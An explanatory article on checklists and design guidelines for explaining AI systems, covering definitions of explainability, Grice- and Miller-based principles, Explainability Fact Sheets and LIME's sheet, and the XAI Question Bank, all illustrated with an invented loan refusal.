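# Checklists and design guidelines for explaining AI systems

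## What are explanation guidelines, and what principles do they start from?

An explanation guideline is a document that describes what a good explanation of an AI system looks like and, often, how to check whether a particular explanation qualifies. Engineers, designers, auditors and regulators use guidelines when a system helps to decide something that matters to people, such as who gets a loan, and someone must be able to explain its results. Guidelines range from a page of questions to a full technical standard. They all start from a general idea about good explanations, frequently one borrowed from philosophy or psychology, and turn it into something a developer can answer, count or test.

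### Explanation, explainability and interpretability

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish the nearest thing to an official vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification, defines explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" understand why an AI system behaves as it does. Because the definition depends on the audience, a system may be explainable to the engineers who built it but not to the customers whose applications it scores.

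An explanation is information that someone gives to a person (the recipient) so that they can understand why an AI system behaves as it does. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification defines it more formally as the result of expressing either a "rationale" or a "justification" in a way that humans can understand. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision, while a justification is information that would suffice for the decision, whether or not the system used it. Read literally, this definition allows a bank to explain a refusal to a customer by giving a good reason that its model never used. Many guidelines are stricter and call for faithfulness, meaning that the explanation truly reflects what the model does.

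Sources disagree about whether interpretability differs from explainability. ISO/IEC acknowledge "terminological inconsistency" in the field and use explainability as the umbrella term. The technology trade group ITI (2022) noted that people often use the two words interchangeably, but the US standards agency NIST (2021) argued that they name distinct requirements. According to JD Supra's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*, a system is explainable under the agency's later risk framework if someone can explain how it operates, and interpretable if someone can explain its outputs in relation to its purpose.

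Even the people consulted on the ISO/IEC specification did not settle on one meaning of "explainability". AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records two proposals, one for policy and one for algorithms. In the online discussion afterwards, one commenter wanted to call a model interpretable only if an expert could predict its output fairly easily. Adam Leon Smith, who was helping to develop the standard, suspected that other experts would not accept this in all cases.

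In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" as if it had an agreed meaning, when it covered several different ideas. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept "ill-defined". The checklist item "Is the system interpretable?" is therefore useless until someone defines the term.

### One refused loan, several explanations

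In an invented case, a woman asks her bank for a loan of £10,000. She earns £28,000 a year, has three other open loans and has held her job for four years. The bank's model gives her a score of 0.40. The bank lends only at 0.50 or above, so it turns her down, and she asks why.

A local explanation covers a single application, while a global one describes how the model scores applicants in general. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) is a template for describing explanation methods. It adds a level in between, the cohort, which here might be everyone with three or more open loans.

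The explanation the bank can offer her depends first on the kind of model it has. If the model is a short scorecard that deducts points for each open loan, it is interpretable by design, and the bank can show her the scorecard. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cites interpretability as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, a comparatively simple statistical method. Under ISO/IEC's draft, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, even if it is fully open to inspection. For a model like that, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, which somebody produces by analysing the model after it has been trained. Four common types of post-hoc explanation would give our applicant quite different answers.

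- A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, might show that she started from the average score of 0.58, lost 0.15 for her open loans and 0.07 for her income, and gained 0.04 for her years in the job.
- A surrogate model is a simpler model that analysts fit to imitate the complex one. A small decision tree might yield the rule that applicants with more than two open loans and an income under £30,000 score below the threshold. LIME, the other widely used attribution method, relies on a local surrogate: it fits a simple linear model to the bank's model for cases close to hers, and the weights of that linear model serve as the attribution.
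- A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change for the output to be different: with one open loan instead of three, she would have got the money.
- An example-based explanation shows her the past applicants whom the model represents as most similar to her, and what happened to their applications.

The counterfactual seems the most user-friendly of these, and loans have long been its standard example. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed the form using an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have needed £45,000 to get a loan. That paper acknowledged that the smallest sufficient change may not be the most helpful one to describe, and that several varied counterfactuals might serve a person better. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues for models that are interpretable by design,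 makes this point more strongly. A useful counterfactual would name the change that the applicant herself would find easiest, but our bank does not know whether she would find it easier to pay off two loans or to find a better-paid job.

She might also misread the advice. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 learns that a balance of $14,000 would have secured the loan. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But her age and income will have changed by then too, and with a complex model, the original statement doesn't guarantee that a $14,000 balance would still be enough.

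### Where the principles come from

Choosing between these answers requires some view of what makes an explanation good. One popular source is the philosopher Paul Grice, who was writing about ordinary conversation. Grice held that people who talk to each other follow a cooperative principle: each contributes what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Under it fall four groups of maxims:

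- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

The psychologist Denis Hilton applied the maxims to explanation. In his account, explaining has two stages. Someone first works out why a thing happened, then conveys it to a particular person to close a gap in what that person knows. A bank that sent our applicant a chart of forty correct SHAP values without comment would be doing the first stage well and the second badly.

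Hilton's argument reached AI researchers largely through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that most work on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and offered some findings to replace those intuitions.

People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than some Q they expected. Our applicant may be asking why the bank refused her rather than accepted her, or why it refused her when it accepted her colleague, and these questions have different answers. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on the same survey, says this helps engineers, since answering a contrastive question requires only the difference between two cases,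 not a full list of causes. Explanations are also selective. People pick one or two causes out of many, with predictable biases, and nobody expects the complete set. Explanations are social too, because the explainer adapts them to what the other person already believes. Miller adds that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do. If the bank told our applicant that most people with her record default, she would still wonder what about her record is the problem.

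In an experiment that Miller describes, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Participants changed their explanation to suit what they thought the listener already knew about George or the fight, and chose the unusual cause that the listener didn't know about.

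*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits the review's point about contrast with inspiring much of the work on counterfactuals, and connects its social point with the demand for explanations that a user can question. Still, the review's evidence is about how people explain things to each other. Miller's claim that it is a good place to start is reasonable and fairly modest.

Lipton considers what it would mean to understand a model and distinguishes three meanings of "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure, for instance when there is a proof that training will always reach a single solution.

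A model can have one of these properties without another, sometimes contrary to expectation. A very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, because nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. The weights of a linear model look meaningful, but Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or infancy.

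Miller and Lipton differ on whether explanations should be tuned to what people will accept, a question every guideline has to face. Miller suggests that where the aim is to build trust, a simpler explanation that people understand and accept may do better than a more probable one. Lipton warns that an explanation optimised to satisfy people can be plausible but false, much as admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when these reasons often disguised discrimination. A guideline that took simplicity from Miller but left out Grice's maxim of quality would reward the bank for giving a simple explanation even if it was false.

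### From a principle to a number

Guidelines work at three levels because sound advice such as "be relevant" is too general to tick off on a checklist. A principle is a general statement about good explanations. A conceptual criterion is a named quality derived from the principle and defined in words. An operational criterion is a test, a measurement or an answerable question that stands in for the conceptual criterion. An item is a single question or entry in a finished checklist.

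The principle "say no more than is needed" comes from Grice's maxim of quantity and has some experimental support. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme, with higher grades for the 3-hour student and lower grades for the 31-hour one. In a later study, the effect vanished among participants who were told that the details had been picked at random. Miller takes this to show that people assume they are told things for a reason, so irrelevant details weaken the effect of relevant ones. The participants were predicting a student's grades, so it is a plausible inference, not a tested result, that padding does the same damage in a letter explaining a loan decision.

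The next step is the conceptual criterion, brevity. Sokol and Flach tie each of Grice's maxims to a named quality. They draw "parsimony" from the maxim of quantity, meaning that an explanation should fill the most gaps in the recipient's knowledge with the fewest arguments. They also take the last step, to something that can be counted. For a counterfactual, brevity means giving as few reasons, or conditions, as possible.

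Suppose the bank can tell our applicant either that she would have succeeded with one open loan instead of three, or that she would have succeeded with two open loans, an income of £30,000 and five years in her job. If smaller counterfactuals are better and we measure size by the number of changes, the first explanation is better because it changes one thing rather than three. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, found that some count the changes while others measure the distance between the original input and the altered one. Three small changes can add up to a shorter distance than one big change, in which case the second explanation would be better by the same criterion.

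The count also leaves out the first half of Grice's maxim, under which speakers should give as much information as required and no more. The review notes that a counterfactual at distance zero, the most compact explanation possible, contains no contrast and so explains nothing. Measured size also doesn't always match the size that people perceive. *FunnyBirds* (2023), which introduces a set of artificial bird images for testing explanation methods, gives the example of a coloured map laid over an image, which takes up far more computer memory than a complicated formula but is much easier to read. Some researchers have used size to measure more than compactness, and *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) used it as a proxy for an explanation's interpretability as a whole.

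Grice's maxims can also be applied without counting. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) included them in the instructions for a language model that presents explanations to students. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used them to design test questions, and *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) tries to satisfy the maxims of quantity and relation together by making its explanations contrastive.

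In *Not What, But How* (2026), a judge gives each answer from a language model a yes or no for each maxim. This method can detect an answer that says too little, which a count of reasons cannot. Grice's maxim of quality was about truth, but in this scheme quality is about whether a response appears genuine and reliable, and none of the labels assess factual correctness.

### The kinds of document

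Writers of guidelines have packaged criteria like these in several forms, for different readers.

- Fact sheets and cards describe an explanation method, its limits and how to read its output, for people who have to choose or use one.
- Question banks collect the questions that users ask about AI systems, so that designers can find out which explanations people need.
- Scoresheets let an assessor rate a whole system item by item.
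- User questionnaires ask the recipients themselves whether an explanation was clear, sufficient or useful.
- Design principles advise the people who build explanations. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, combined ideas from Grice, Miller and others with interviews of six nursing staff and six AI experts, and arrived at ten.
- Company guidelines do the same job in-house. SAP's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, from the German software firm, ties the scope and content of an explanation to how risky the use is.
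- Regulators' guidance and standards come from official bodies, and range from the ISO/IEC specification to the *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that NIST published in final form in September 2021.

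## What should be known about an explanation method before it is used?

Two methods that both report "feature importance" may measure different things. SHAP scores features for a single prediction, while permutation importance describes the whole model. To calculate permutation importance, an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much worse the model performs. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, a review of medical prediction models, found that many studies reported feature importance without making clear which question they meant to answer. A bank that confuses the two methods could tell our loan applicant which features affect its model's predictions in general when she had asked about her own refusal.

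Sokol and Flach propose Explainability Fact Sheets to inform anyone choosing an explanation method. Each sheet describes one method under 36 headings, grouped into five dimensions: functional, operational, usability, safety and validation. Researchers can also fill one in while building a method, in which case it is called a "Work Sheet".

Sokol and Flach compiled the headings from the literature on explainable AI. They read papers introducing new methods, to find the unstated criteria that had guided design and evaluation, and papers from computer science and the social sciences that proposed criteria explicitly. They write that they changed these criteria only by grouping similar ideas that went by different names. They do not say how they searched or how many papers they read, so it is hard to judge how much of the field they covered.

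### What an engineer would check

The nine functional items determine whether a method suits the task. The right-hand column summarises Sokol and Flach's entries for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case.

| Functional item | Question | Entry for LIME |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Problem supervision level | What kind of learning does it suit? | Supervised and semi-supervised |
| F2 Problem type | Classification, regression or clustering? | Regression, and classifiers that output probabilities |
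| F3 Explanation target | Data, model or predictions? | Predictions only |
| F4 Explanation breadth | One case, a cohort or the whole model? | One case |
| F5 Computational complexity | How much time and computing power? | No figure, but a list of the costly steps |
| F6 Applicable model class | Any model, one family or one type? | Any model |
| F7 Relation to the predictive system | Part of the model, or post-hoc? | Post-hoc |
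| F8 Compatible feature types | Numbers, categories or both? | Both; the code converts images and text first |
| F9 Caveats and assumptions | What else could go wrong? | The official code groups numbers into bins before it samples |

The ten operational items concern deployment. An engineer would probably think of several without a checklist: whether the explanation is a number, a plot, a text or a formal argument (explanatory medium, O2), whether the user can respond to it (system interaction, O3), who it is for (audience, O6), what it is for (function, O7), and how much it reduces predictive performance (trust versus performance, O9).

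The other five are easier to overlook. An explanation may consist of an association, a contrast or a causal mechanism (explanation family, O1). Most explanations are not causal, so the sheet should include a warning to users about this (causality versus actionability, O8). The bank's model may accept our applicant once she has one open loan instead of three, but closing the other two would not necessarily make her more likely to repay.

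Explanation domain (O4) is the vocabulary an explanation uses. LIME explains an image classifier in terms of super-pixels (patches of neighbouring pixels) because people couldn't make sense of a list of single pixels. Data and model transparency (O5) covers what people must be able to understand for an explanation to work. For example, they can follow an explanation that mentions a room's temperature, but not one that mentions the squared sum of its temperature and height.

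Provenance (O10) is whether the information in an explanation comes from the model, the data or both. If the bank reads out the points on its scorecard, the explanation comes from the model, but if it shows our applicant the past customers most like her, much of the explanation comes from the data and its quality depends on those records. Sokol and Flach would like every explanation to show which training cases influenced the prediction and how the model's parameters contributed. An auditor might then discover that a refusal was based on a few outdated files.

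### What the recipient needs

Many of the eleven usability items come from social science, and four correspond to Grice's maxims of conversation. Soundness (U1) matches the maxim of quality, contextfullness (U3) the maxim of manner, personalisation (U10) the maxim of relation, and parsimony (U11) the maxim of quantity.

To measure the soundness, or faithfulness, of a post-hoc method, Sokol and Flach suggest running the explanation's own model and the original model on the same cases and measuring how well their outputs agree. Completeness (U2) is how well an explanation carries over to other cases. One measure is the share of cases it applies to. If the rule about applicants with more than two open loans and an income under £30,000 applied to 120 of the bank's 1,000 applicants, that share would be 0.12, but whether the rule is right about those 120 would need to be checked separately.

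Contextfullness means stating the conditions under which an explanation holds, so that people don't apply it too broadly. Sokol's *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, slides for a 2023 course, adds the note "It only holds for people older than 25" to an explanation of a refused loan. Interactiveness (U4) would let our applicant, if she isn't interested in hearing about her loans, ask what would have happened with a higher income. Actionability (U5) means preferring reasons she can do something about, such as open loans, to reasons she can't, such as her age. Chronology (U6) means preferring recent causes. If paying off any one of three loans would be enough for approval, people find it most natural to blame the newest.

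An explanation is coherent (U7) if it agrees with what the recipient already believes. Sokol and Flach argue that people mostly don't care about the reasoning behind a decision they expected, unless that reasoning is fundamentally flawed. When a decision surprises them, they compare the explanation with their own understanding of how things work, and the explainer should find and fill the gap in that understanding. People also more readily accept arguments that fit their beliefs and tend to ignore information that doesn't, so aiming for coherence is slightly dangerous. If our applicant already thinks that banks dislike people with several loans, she will accept an explanation about her loans even if her income was the main reason for the model's decision.

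Novelty (U8) can conflict with coherence, since an explanation should draw attention to something unusual rather than repeat what the person knows. Complexity (U9) should suit the recipient and be low by default. Coherence, novelty, complexity and personalisation all depend on what the recipient knows and believes, but the bank has only her application form. Some researchers have found more tractable versions of these properties. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020) took the general idea of coherence from the fact sheets, defined three concrete properties based on it, and used them to evaluate explanations of whether a health claim is true.

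### Safety and validation

Information leakage (S1) covers what an explanation reveals about the model or the training data. If the model uses exact cut-offs, a counterfactual is likely to disclose them. A nearest-neighbour model decides by looking up the most similar past cases, so explaining its decision to our applicant could mean showing her other customers' records. To reduce leakage, Sokol and Flach suggest giving fewer reasons, explaining aggregated data, or replacing exact values with directions such as "slightly more".

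Explanation misuse (S2) covers what people could do with the information that explanations leak. Whoever fills in the sheet should consider how many explanations a competitor would need to copy the model, or a customer would need to game it. The risk depends on the audience, since a tool for certifying a system usually reveals more than a tool for customers.

Explanation invariance (S3) has two parts, stability and consistency. A method is stable if it always gives the same explanation for the same model and case. It is consistent if it gives similar explanations for similar cases, and if its explanation of a case remains comparable when developers retrain or replace the model. If our applicant asks twice on the same afternoon and hears first about her loans and then about her income, the method is unstable, and she cannot tell which answer to act on.

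Explanation quality (S4) ties the quality of an explanation to the quality of the prediction it explains. The recipient should know if the model's confidence in a prediction is low or if its training data included few similar cases, because a poor prediction can't be expected to have a sensible explanation. A counterfactual can have this problem when it describes an applicant unlike anyone in the training data.

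The last two items cover tests of the method, through user studies (V1) or synthetic experiments (V2). Sokol and Flach offer some cautions about user studies. Participants recruited online are all comfortable with computers, and people asked to pick the best of several explanations should be free to pick none. People also tend to find a claim more believable simply because it comes with an explanation.

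### LIME's completed sheet

The paper's supplement is a full sheet for LIME, and its most useful entries concern instability. LIME invents the cases to which it fits its linear model, obtains the original model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to those closest to the case it is explaining. Sokol's course slides on surrogate explainers write the aim as minimising the linear model's complexity plus its error, which for our bank would be:

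error = Σ weight × (bank model's score − linear model's score)²

The sum is over invented applicants that LIME draws at random, so a second run uses different ones and may produce different weights. More samples should help, but Sokol and Flach note that there is no guidance on how many would be enough.

For tables of data, LIME's official code adds a further source of randomness. It sorts numbers into bins, so that our applicant's income of £28,000 might become "£20,000 to £35,000", and creates the invented applicants from these bins. The bank's model can't score a bin, so the code converts each one back into an actual income by picking a random value within it. One run might send the model £21,000 and the next £34,000. In the slides on surrogates, a small example of this conversion ends in two question marks, because the bins alone don't determine the original numbers. Binning also spreads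 the sample well beyond the applicant's immediate neighbourhood, though the weighting makes up for some of that.

One remedy on the sheet is to fix the random seed so that the code draws the same sample every time. Our applicant would then get the same answer however often she asked. But the choice of seed is arbitrary, and another seed might have given her a different answer.

LIME does poorly on usability, with only soundness and parsimony, of the eleven entries, getting better than a "no" or a heavily qualified "yes". Its explanations don't generalise and can't adapt to the person reading them. They don't take account of time order, prior beliefs, novelty or the original model's confidence in its prediction. They show which factors mattered to a decision, but not how much the applicant would need to change.

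Sokol and Flach's sheet for LIME has weaknesses. Under soundness, they name three errors to measure: near the case, near the closest point where the model's decision changes, and over the whole data set. They report no values for these errors. They mark contextfullness "not applicable" because LIME's explanations apply to a single case, although they say this item can be used to warn that an explanation is strictly local. They also write that nobody has studied the consistency of LIME's explanations, but their paper cites studies that found a lack of stability.

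Other researchers have since built tests for some of these properties. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore et al., 2021) applies a set of measures to LIME and SHAP. One is how similar a method's explanations of the same case are from run to run. Another is how well an explanation can be used to change the outcome, which is close to what our applicant wants to know.

### Properties that get lost in the code

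Much of LIME's problem with bins comes from its official implementation, not from the idea of fitting a simple model around a case. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019) complain that people mistake LIME for surrogate explanation as a whole. Their alternative, bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself"), is a framework that lets developers choose the components of a surrogate explainer.

According to the sheet's entry on applicable models, LIME works with any model in theory, but its official code can explain a classifier only if the classifier outputs probabilities, because the code fits a linear regression to the model's outputs. A bank whose model returns only "accept" or "refuse" could not use this code. Surrogates in general do not have this limit, and the slides on surrogates list plain yes-or-no classifiers among the models that surrogates can explain.

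Counterfactuals lose different properties when they are implemented. In principle, a person can question them and ask for another one, and Miller's review of the social science suggests that they could satisfy most of the criteria on the list. But many programs print only the first counterfactual that their algorithm finds. A guarantee can also fail because of the data set or the application, which is why Sokol and Flach want each sheet, or each part of it, labelled as describing the theory, an implementation or a mixture of the two. Students on Sokol's 2023 course could choose, as a small project, to set out one method's assumptions and where its most popular implementation departs from them.

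### Criteria that conflict

No method can do well on all 36 items. For example, a method that works with any model can't use a particular model's internal workings. It has to be post-hoc, and it adds its own layer between the model and the recipient, which can make its explanations less faithful to the model.

Faithfulness also competes with completeness, because a simple rule that covers many applicants will probably be wrong about some of them. The studies that Sokol and Flach cite disagree about which matters more. Kulesza and colleagues, who studied explanations of music recommendations, concluded that both matter but that designers should favor completeness if they have to choose. Eiband and colleagues held that the choice depends largely on the application. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that faithfulness is necessary in most cases, while the importance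 of other properties, including completeness, depends on the use. For a refused loan, faithfulness seems the safer priority, because a false reason could lead our applicant to pay off the wrong debt, whereas a slightly false account of why a song was recommended does little harm.

By Sokol and Flach's definitions, ordinary counterfactuals lack completeness because they are always specific to one case. But Sokol and Flach give this specificity as the reason that counterfactuals put completeness before soundness. They probably swapped the two terms, since Sokol's later slides mark counterfactuals as sound but not complete.

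They also treat plausibility as part of soundness when they report Walton's view that people prefer plausible explanations. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025) gives a good example of why plausibility and soundness should be kept separate. Suppose a flawed medical classifier distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background will be faithful to the classifier but seem absurd to a doctor.

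Safety conflicts with helpfulness. Sokol imagines an applicant who learns that she would have got the loan if she had been older than 30. It would help her if the bank added that this threshold applies to people who earn more than £25,000, but she would then know two of the model's cut-offs and might be tempted to "round up" her income next time. If the bank says only that a "slightly" higher income would help, it protects the model but doesn't tell her how much more she needs to earn.

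Sokol and Flach do not discuss a further conflict, between invariance and soundness. They would like explanations of the same case to be comparable across models, because they think an explanation should ideally reflect the world and not the quirks of one model. But if two banks refuse the same woman a loan for different reasons, faithful explanations of the decisions should differ.

They offer no general ranking of the criteria but do suggest some practical fixes. Developers can label by hand the features that people can change, or make a static explanation interactive by putting it inside a dialogue system. In the slides, Sokol advises choosing between competing properties and justifying the choice.

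### A sheet instead of a standard

Sokol and Flach admit that filling in 36 items properly is a lot of work. They say it can be done in stages and by someone other than the method's inventor, because anyone who knows the method or its code can write a sheet, even years later. Describing a data set, by contrast, requires knowing how it was collected. They still think a method's designers and programmers are best placed to describe it.

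People who report on their own explanation method have a reason to describe it favorably. Sokol and Flach chose self-reporting to help designers and users make better choices. As a safeguard, they proposed a public repository where anyone could contribute to the fact sheets, each sheet would have a version history, and reviewers could check contributions much as they do on OpenReview, a website that hosts open peer review.

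Some items have no right answer. For example, nobody can definitively measure whether an explanation is coherent with people's beliefs. Sokol and Flach therefore separate quantitative items, which an author can measure or settle with a plain statement, from qualitative ones, which need an argument or a user study. They maintain that even an informal discussion of a vague property is better than none. This is reasonable, but informal discussions of two methods will be hard to compare, and helping people compare methods was a large part of the checklist's purpose.

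Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to choose an Explainability Method?* that the sheets mix facts about a method with the needs of the people who receive its explanations. Privacy, for instance, could mean hiding the model, certain customers or certain features, depending on the case. A general answer on the sheet is too vague to help with a particular use, but a specific one has to be rewritten for each new use.

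Sokol and Flach avoided calling their list a standard because they thought enforcement might slow research and put people off. They left it to bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE to build standards on the list if they wished. Users of a fact sheet can take as much of it as they want. The paper also defends the format by comparing it to the checklists surgical teams use to account for every instrument after an operation. That comparison fits poorly with letting users choose what to take, since a surgical count works only if the team counts everything.

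### What became of the format

In 2020, Sokol and Flach were preparing sheets for other popular methods, starting with counterfactuals, and planned a website where developers and users could submit their own. No such collection seems to have appeared, and the LIME sheet may still be the only full one publicly available. Without the planned website, outsiders have no shared place to correct what a method's inventor writes. Sokol went on teaching the 36 items, and the course slides on surrogates include a short table of properties that resembles the functional part of a sheet.

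Vermeire and colleagues, some of whom worked at the insurer AXA, reused the fact sheets most clearly. They condensed them and a similar framework by Hall and colleagues into an "ID card" that describes only the method. The card covers what the method is compatible with, what its explanations contain, how it produces them, and how to use it. A separate card and a questionnaire record what the recipient needs. An expert still has to match methods to needs case by case, because one property may serve several needs and one need may depend on several properties.

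Others built similar formats in parallel. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, describes an "XAI Toolsheet" in *Making It Easier to Compare the Tools for Explainable AI*. It has 22 entries on a single page, including practical matters that the fact sheets omit, such as a tool's licence and the support available for it. The organisation planned a database of toolsheets for 152 tools published between 2015 and 2021. It names seven earlier documentation formats as inspiration, but not the Explainability Fact Sheets. LIME has an entry in the OECD's public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but the entry does not use Sokol and Flach's format.

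Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration added measured results, which LIME's sheet lacks. Half of their "explainability card" for medical devices describes the method, its context of use, its limitations and how it was validated. The other half reports scores for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order, so that doctors spend time only on explanations that have passed the tests that are easier to run. As a trial, the team scored two methods that draw heatmaps over images, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and when the team rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy held steady. The card has no pass mark, so thresholds must be set and justified for each application.

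## How do designers find out which explanations people need?

A bank can learn from a fact sheet what LIME does, but not whether its customers want the explanations LIME produces. Several procedures for finding this out treat an explanation as an answer to a question, so they start by collecting questions. The best-known collection is the XAI Question Bank (XAI means explainable AI), which Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) published in *Questioning the AI*. This Miller worked at IBM and did not write the review of social science.

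### How the question bank came about

Liao and colleagues started with a list of nine explanation methods, such as feature importance and counterfactual examples, drawn from surveys of the field, and worked out which questions each could answer. They took four types of question from Lim and Dey's earlier research on devices that react to their surroundings: How, Why, Why not and What if. They added two more based on the list of methods. "How to be that" covers what would have to change, usually as little as possible, for the result to be different. "How to still be this" covers how much could change without altering the result. Three further types cover facts about the training data, the output and the system's performance, making nine types of question in total.

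Each type has a main question, such as "Why is this instance given this prediction?", and a few variants. A How question might be "What is the system's overall logic?" Questions about the data cover its source and the sample size.

To find out what was missing from the bank, the team interviewed 20 designers and user-experience researchers at IBM, who between them worked on 16 products. Most of them listed the questions that users of one product would ask before they saw cards showing the bank's question types, so the cards could not shape their lists. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the nine types covered 124 of them, or 73%. Of the other 46, the team set aside 22 that made sense only for a particular product, such as a request for an article's summary. The remaining 24 went into a new group called "Others", with questions about how the system will change over time, what a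 technical term means and what other people have experienced with the system. The finished bank has about 50 questions.

### Questions that the techniques answer badly

The designers often gave Why and Why not questions the highest priority, and users of every product asked them. People tended to ask after a surprising result, when they wanted to know why the system hadn't done what they expected. Most techniques answered only Why questions. One interviewee, who worked on a tool for predicting sales, found LIME unsatisfying. It might list boot cut as the reason a garment wouldn't sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Why not questions are hard to answer partly because the software often has no information about which alternative the person had in mind.

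Most techniques for explaining the whole model describe its general logic, but many users only wanted to know the top few factors, or whether the model used a particular factor. Designers repeatedly ranked performance last among the cards. They disliked confidence scores because users couldn't tell from a number whether to rely on the system, and they thought it more useful to explain the system's limitations, including the kinds of mistake it makes.

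Users also wanted reasons so they could decide what to do next. A designer of a supply-chain tool pointed out that nobody can do much about a delivery delay caused by bad weather, but a quick phone call might resolve a smaller problem.

Only three of the users' questions called for a counterfactual, and the designers gave these questions a low priority. This is weak evidence that people don't want counterfactuals, because few commercial products offered them at the time and people seldom ask for something they have never seen. Once the cards had introduced the idea, several designers thought of uses for it, such as letting supply-chain managers try out different plans. A bank that only counts its customers' questions could wrongly conclude that they don't want counterfactuals.

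Preferences also depend on how the question is asked. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a survey in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% versus 20.6%). It also describes a British citizens' jury study in which participants had to choose between an accurate system and an explainable one, and 86–92% chose accuracy for healthcare.

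The question bank's main weakness is that its makers asked designers at one company what users ask, rather than asking the users. Most of the designers' products supported analysis or decisions at work, and someone who has just been refused a loan may have different questions.

### From questions to a design

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a four-step procedure. They developed it with 21 designers, data scientists and researchers from one large technology company, and tried it with a team building a system for doctors and nurses at a hospital. The system predicted patients' risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay.

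The first step is to collect questions. Interviewers establish what the system will do, then ask people what they would want to know about it, why they would ask that and what a good answer would look like. In the hospital case, nine doctors and research nurses asked 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The person who asked twelve had worked extensively with AI, so this step probably gives more weight to people who already know what to ask. Teams that can't interview many users may go through the question bank with the few they have, or on their own. Working without users is convenient, but designers then go back to guessing what users want to know.

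In the second step, the team sorts the questions into types, decides which types to prioritise, and separately summarises people's reasons for asking. All nine participants asked "Why" questions, six asked "How to be that" questions, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. Those four wanted to know things like which patients the system might do worse on, rather than a standard performance figure. The team used the participants' reasons to derive five requirements, such as helping doctors find the most useful next step and judge whether a particular prediction was reliable.

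In the third step, engineers join the designers to match each priority to a technique. The table below summarises Liao and colleagues' guide for doing this, with questions from the loan case. Among the guide's less familiar techniques, Anchors searches for rules that keep a prediction the same, ProtoDash picks out typical cases, and CEM and DiCE look for changes that would alter the result.

| Type | In the loan case | What to show | Example techniques |
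|---|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model score people? | Overall weights, rules or a simplified decision tree | Global feature importance, surrogate tree |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | The main factors, a rule that fits the case, or similar cases | SHAP, LIME, Anchors |
| Why not | Why didn't it accept me? | Changes needed for the other result, or typical accepted cases | CEM, ProtoDash |
| How to be that | What would get me accepted? | Features that would alter the result if they changed | CEM, DiCE |
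| How to still be this | (From a successful applicant) How far could my income fall? | Ranges or rules that keep the result the same | CEM, Anchors |
| What if | What if I earned £35,000? | The new prediction | Partial dependence plot, What-If Tool |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy, uncertainty and known limitations | Standard metrics, model cards |
| Data | Whose records did it learn from? | Source, size, coverage and possible biases | Datasheets |
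| Output | What does a score of 0.40 mean? | What the output covers and how to use it | Model cards |

The hospital team chose feature importance for "Why" questions, CEM for "How to be that" questions, a panel of facts about the training data, and a confidence estimate for each prediction. The guide suggested SHAP and LIME for "Why" questions, but the team used another method because it could reuse code from an earlier project.

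The fourth step is to draft a design, test it against the requirements and revise it. The first draft listed the risk factors whose removal would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, including a past visit to the emergency department, which no doctor can undo. One participant had already said that advice must be feasible: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." So the engineers stopped CEM from suggesting features that nobody can change. With help from medical experts, the team linked many of the remaining features to something a doctor could do, such as "smoking" to programmes for quitting and "pneumonia risk" to a vaccine order.

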